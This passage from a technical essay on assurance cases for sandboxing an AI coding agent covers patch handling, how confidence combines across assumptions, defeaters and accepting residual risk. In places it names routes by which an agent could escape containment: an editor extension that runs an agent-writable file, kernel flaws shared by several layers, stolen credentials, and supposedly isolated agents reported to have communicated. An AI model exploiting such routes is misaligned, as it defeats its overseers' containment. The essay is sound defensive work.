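- **The flaw contradicts an assumption.** The old tests no longer support the pinned version, because somebody has found a counterexample. The developer should stop using the program until a fixed version passes the tests.
- **The effect is unclear.** The developer should treat the assumption as false until someone has investigated.
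- **The flaw is serious but does not affect an assumption.** The developer should test the fixed version and install it within a few days.
- **The update contains no security fix.** It can wait for the next scheduled review.

The first two cases are much easier to manage if the developer has prepared a weaker variant. While the new editor is being tested, the developer can read the agent's work in a plain text viewer. This is inconvenient, but the developer doesn't have to choose between a version with a known flaw and an untested one.

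The speed of the tests matters too. Suppose the editor's maker releases an update every 30 days and the developer suspends the editor during each test. A two-week manual review would make the editor unavailable almost half the time, while an hour-long automated test would make it unavailable about 0.1% of the time. For programs that change often, the safety case should therefore depend on evidence from tests that are quick to repeat. Expert testing is better suited to the hypervisor if it changes less often, though the developer may still have to install an urgent fix before the experts can retest it.

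Customers of a hosted CI service can pin the build image and the steps they use, but not the service itself. They could run their own build machines, but they would then have to install security fixes and erase the machines after each build. For most projects, keeping all keys off the service is easier, and it ensures that a change in how the service supplies keys cannot expose one.

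## How much confidence the whole argument carries

Even if every check in the plan passes, leaving the developer fairly sure of each assumption, the containment claim is less certain than most of them because it needs them all to be true. The recommended design relies on about a dozen assumptions: five that components meet their guarantees, five from the deployment's own module, and a few from the fixes to Git, the editor and the CI machines.

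### Twelve assumptions at 98%

Suppose the developer is 98% confident in each of twelve necessary assumptions. This is a subjective probability, which measures belief and not an observed failure rate. If the assumptions are independent, learning that one is false would not change the developer's confidence in the others, and the probability that all twelve are true is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.7847

or about 78%.

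Without independence, the developer can't simply multiply, but there is still a guaranteed minimum. The chance that at least one assumption is false can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one false) ≤ 12 × 0.02 = 0.24
P(all true) ≥ 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

Confidence in the whole argument is at its minimum of 76% only if no two assumptions can be false together. If all twelve are always true or false together, it is 98%. To raise the minimum to 95%, the developer would need about 99.6% confidence in each assumption.

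Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call these calculations the product and the sum of doubts. They once proposed both for safety cases in general but no longer do, because the results fall with every level of an argument and take little account of its structure. They now choose a formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. Their example has three subclaims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

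| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on one another. | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent. | Product | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each makes the next more likely. | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the circumstances. | Average | 85% |
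| Each supports the whole claim, but they deal with the same concerns. | Highest single value | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently. | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The environment assumptions belong in the first three rows because one false assumption is enough to break containment. Averaging the confidence in each would give 98% no matter how many assumptions there were. An average is suitable only when the subclaims cover different circumstances, such as separate operating conditions.

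These calculations can also show where more work would help. If the developer is 90% confident about the editor and 99.5% confident in each of the other eleven assumptions, the minimum confidence in the whole argument is 84.5%. Raising confidence in the editor to 98% would raise that minimum to 92.5%, while a perfect proof of the transfer step would add only half a percentage point.

### When one flaw defeats several layers

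If the argument needs several assumptions to all hold, a shared cause of failure can bring overall confidence closer to the 98% end of the range, because the assumptions are more likely to fail together than separately. With layers of defence, a shared cause lowers confidence, because containment fails only if every layer fails, and a shared cause makes that more likely.

For example, the hypervisor should confine the agent, and a monitor on the workstation should stop anything that gets out. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.25%. But both depend on the workstation's kernel. If there is a 1% chance of a kernel flaw that defeats both, and this is included in each layer's 5%, the chance that both fail is

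0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116

where 0.0404 is each layer's chance of failing if the kernel has no such flaw. The result is more than four times the independent figure. A third layer on the same kernel would only reduce it to about 1.01%, because no number of layers above the kernel can remove the 1%.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns that redundant components may share software, communication links or power. The example deployment has several other shared causes:

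- **A credential:** an agent that obtains the developer's login may be able to change the editor's settings, push code and edit the CI configuration.
- **A supplier:** if the project uses GitHub for its repository, CI builds, stored keys and reviews, one compromise of GitHub could defeat all four.
- **A list:** the transfer step refuses to copy the settings files on a list, and the testers may use the same list to place their markers. If the list omits a kind of file, the transfer step will copy it and the marker tests will not reveal the danger.

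Separate sandboxes aren't independent either if the agents inside can communicate, as METR found that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had done.

Independence therefore needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence in a claim and an automatic analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two are independent, together they provide 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that they are independent enough, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives just under 90%. This is too pessimistic, because the tests alone provided 95% and adding the analysis should not lower that. When independence is in doubt, the highest single value, here 95%, is the better minimum.

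### When the agent looks for the false assumption

A false assumption causes harm only if something triggers the flaw. Write q for the probability that the assumption is false, and t for the probability that something triggers the flaw if there is one. The risk is

q × t

If q is 10% and accidental use would expose the flaw 1% of the time (t = 0.01), the risk is 0.1%. If the agent reliably finds the flaw, t is close to 1 and the risk is near 10%. That is about a hundred times higher, even though the assumption is no more likely to be false.

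By Bayes' theorem, a clean record lowers q only from 10% to 9.9%, because a program with the flaw would still get through the period without an incident 99% of the time. For the twelve assumptions, each 98% likely to hold, the risk from accidents is at most 0.24% if each flaw has the same 1% chance of exposure. If the agent can find any flaw, that limit rises to 24%.

Extra layers still help against such an agent, but less than they help against accidents. Suppose a second, independent layer also has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. If accidents trigger the two flaws independently, the risk from accidents falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The risk from an agent that can find both flaws falls only from 10% to 1%.

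A developer might object that most agents will never look for a flaw. If there is a 5% chance that this one will, the risk from the first layer alone is

0.10 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. That may be a reasonable estimate of overall risk, but it can't support the containment claim, which covers whatever the agent tries.

### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the first account of their stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), argues that each step should be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. A step that only makes its conclusion likely may be missing a subclaim. If a step can't yet be made deductive, the paper suggests adding a side-claim that something is missing. This side-claim has no evidence beneath it, which serves as a reminder that the step is unfinished.

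Other side-claims state the conditions that make a step deductive. For example, someone who had to support the condition that only the editor and its helpers open the project folder might have noticed that Git had been left out.

The method also separates what a test measured from what the result means. "No marker ran when the tester opened the folder" is a measurement. The useful claim is "The editor runs nothing from the folder", and whether the measurement supports it depends on whether the markers covered every kind of file that matters. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests measures that compare how likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were true and if it were false, much as Kaur does for expert testing. Repeating a set of tests that has already passed usually adds little. A different kind of evidence, such as a source review, adds more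 if an unsafe editor would be unlikely to pass it.

The finished argument should be "indefeasible", which means the developer must have considered every credible doubt and be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Other doubts may remain, but the developer has to record them in the safety case and explain why they are acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate, for instance because the tests used an older build of the editor. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a marker that runs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, adds "contextual doubt", which is doubt about outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control. Most doubts about unvetted software are of this kind.

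### A defeater for the editor assumption

Suppose the safety case claims that, in Restricted Mode, neither the editor nor any program it starts runs code from the folder. The marker tests have passed, but a reviewer still has doubts about extensions. The table uses invented findings to show how the method handles that doubt.

| Stage | Entry in the safety case | Status of the editor claim |
|---|---|---|
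| Doubt | Restricted Mode may not stop every extension. | Unsupported |
| Defeater | A code-checking extension runs in the untrusted folder and loads a rules file that the agent can write. | Unsupported |
| Investigation | The developer once overrode the setting that disables this extension. A new marker in the rules file runs when the folder opens. The defeater is sustained. | Unsupported |
| Change | The developer removes the extension, runs the checker in the agent's virtual machine and adds the rules file to the marker tests. | Unsupported until the new tests pass |
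| Answer | No installed extension runs in an untrusted folder. The evidence is the new list of extensions and a test in which the same marker no longer runs. The defeater is refuted. | Supported |

The claim becomes unsupported as soon as the reviewer raises the doubt (the "defeater"), and so does every claim that depends on it, including the containment claim. Bloomfield and Rushby don't automatically mark the challenged claim false, because a defeater may only show that the argument for the claim is inadequate. After the change, the refuted defeater stays in the safety case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can read the answer.

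*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for raising or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement and the potential effect on the argument. The reason is especially important for a dismissed defeater, because reviewers need to check it.

The remaining doubt in the example is that another extension might load a kind of file that nobody marked. Before accepting this as a residual doubt, the developer has to consider how likely it is that accepting it is a mistake, and the worst that could happen if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual risk significant if it is above the threshold for concern by itself, and they don't allow significant risks in a finished case. This risk is significant because an agent could look for such a file and then run code with the developer's permissions.

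The developer could reduce the risk by running the editor in its own virtual machine, with no keys and no network. Harmful code might still change what the developer sees during a review, so the final comparison should use a plain text viewer outside that machine. The remaining risk may then be minor. Minor risks also need a limit, because together they can exceed the threshold. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten minor risks might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

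Counting defeaters is a poor way to measure progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a "Baconian probability", written x|y, where x is the number of resolved defeaters and y is the total. A score of 19|20 seems good, but the unresolved defeater could be a way out of the sandbox. An author could also improve the score by adding defeaters that are easy to refute.

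### A May 2026 proposal for calculating confidence

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate confidence throughout a safety argument. They represent confidence in each claim, assumption or piece of evidence with three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). The base rate (a) is the probability the assessor would assign without any evidence, and the expected probability is b + a × u.

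For unvetted software, this notation is more informative than a single probability. With a base rate of 50%, an editor that nobody has examined and an editor with evenly balanced evidence would both have an expected probability of 50%. In the notation, the first is (0, 0, 1) and the second is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so a reader can tell that the first needs investigation.

Assessors can convert test results into these values. With r successes, s failures and the usual setting for a true-or-false claim,

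b = r / (r + s + 2)
d = s / (r + s + 2)
u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The earlier 300 clean trials of the daemon would give a belief of about 0.993 and an uncertainty of 0.007. Like the trials, these values apply only to ordinary use.

The method combines values according to the structure of the argument. It has one operation for subclaims that must all be true, another for alternatives, and several for combining evidence about the same claim. Each link also has its own values for how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and if it is false. An assessor can leave a goal conditional on an assumption, or factor confidence in the assumption into the final result.

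Herd and colleagues tried the method on one small argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with seven goals, three pieces of evidence and one assumption. They chose the input values themselves. With no information about the evidence, the top goal was completely uncertain. With full belief in all the evidence, the top goal had 0.86 belief and 0.14 uncertainty, because the links added uncertainty. With mixed evidence, it had 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Reducing confidence in the assumption also lowered confidence in the top goal.

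One piece of the mixed evidence had a disbelief of 0.3, but it supported one of two alternatives, so most of that disbelief disappeared higher in the argument. This reduction is correct only if the alternatives don't share a cause of failure. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate this independence assumption. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence and better ways to choose the many link values for future work. The trial shows that an assessor can carry out the calculation, but not that the results are accurate.

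### Graydon and Holloway's objection

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier methods. Each method's supporters had usually offered a single example with a plausible result. When Graydon and Holloway changed the supporters' own examples, nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results, though later papers sometimes say all twelve did. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose.

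Some methods hid missing or contrary evidence. If 19 of 20 subclaims have strong support and one has almost none, the average is still high, even if the weak subclaim concerns a fatal hazard. Other results depended on how the author divided the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%.

In another example, which is especially relevant to environment assumptions, a method calculated confidence that a system was safe partly from confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. A developer who used this method could report high confidence in safety with almost no reason to think the list was complete.

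Graydon and Holloway found only limited evidence that any method worked in practice. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students and used the same data to set up and assess its method. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

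In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby replied that most of the implausible results come from using one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every step and dealt with every defeater. Reviewers would reject the unsupported subclaim or the incomplete hazard list before any calculation. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 85% reduces confidence in safety from 89.9% to 76.5%. They call the example of splitting a subclaim contrived, because smaller parts would normally have less evidence and so lower confidence.

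The reply deals well with the extreme examples but doesn't answer the objection about evidence, because Bloomfield and Rushby have not tested whether arguments with higher scores fail less often. They also recommended the product and sum of doubts only a year earlier, and the same argument can receive a very different score under the new formulas.

They make a fair case that avoiding numbers has risks too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood "fair chance" to mean different things. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather. For the example deployment, numbers help find the weakest assumption and show how quickly doubt adds up, but they shouldn't be the reason for approving it.

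### Deciding with an assumption still open

Some assumptions will remain neither supported nor refuted. For example, if expert testers fail to escape from the virtual machine, the developer may still have little reason to think that an agent would fail too. The decision-maker can then delay deployment until there is better evidence, narrow the claim, limit the agent's authority, or name the risk and accept it.

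**Narrowing the claim** means no longer relying on the open assumption. If the doubt is about the editor, the developer can switch to the prepared variant in which the editor stays closed. People then have to keep it closed, or the claim won't describe the deployment they use. Narrowing works less well for the hypervisor, because the agent depends on the hypervisor whenever it runs. Changing "whatever the agent tries" to "unless the agent can break the hypervisor" would make the claim accurate, but it would exclude the attack the developer is worried about.

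**Limiting the agent's authority** reduces the damage if the assumption is false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula for combining the two possibilities:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Suppose confidence in the safety argument (P) is 76%, and the chance of serious loss is 0.1% if the argument is correct (R₁) and 20% if it is wrong (R₂). The overall risk is then about 4.9%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer moves the work to a spare computer with no keys or private files, R₂ might fall to 2% and the overall risk to about 0.6%. Lowering R₂ is usually the best response, because it helps even if nobody can estimate the chance that the argument is wrong.

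**Accepting the risk by name** should come last. The assurance tree's "accepted as a risk" mark is a start, but the decision-maker also needs to state what could happen and who is responsible. An entry for the hypervisor might read:

> The installed hypervisor may contain a flaw that lets the agent reach the workstation. Testers looked for two weeks and found none. If one exists, the agent could read or change everything on the workstation, which holds no keys or customer data. The workstation's owner accepts this risk for 30 days, or until someone publishes a relevant flaw.

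The person who signs should understand the entry. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a personal statement explaining why they understand the argument well enough, listing what they do not understand and whether it matters. They would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict outcomes, challenge it and revise it. The team designed tests of these abilities but has not yet checked whether the tests work.

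The person also needs the authority to accept the loss. The workstation's owner can accept having to rebuild it, but can't accept on users' behalf the risk that someone will use a stolen publishing key to put harmful software on their computers. The developer should remove the key or get a decision from someone answerable to the project's users.

Accepted risks add up, as other doubts do. If three necessary assumptions each have a 5% chance of being false, accepting each one can seem reasonable on its own, but together they lower the guaranteed minimum confidence by 15 percentage points. The decision-maker should therefore review all the accepted risks together whenever someone proposes another.
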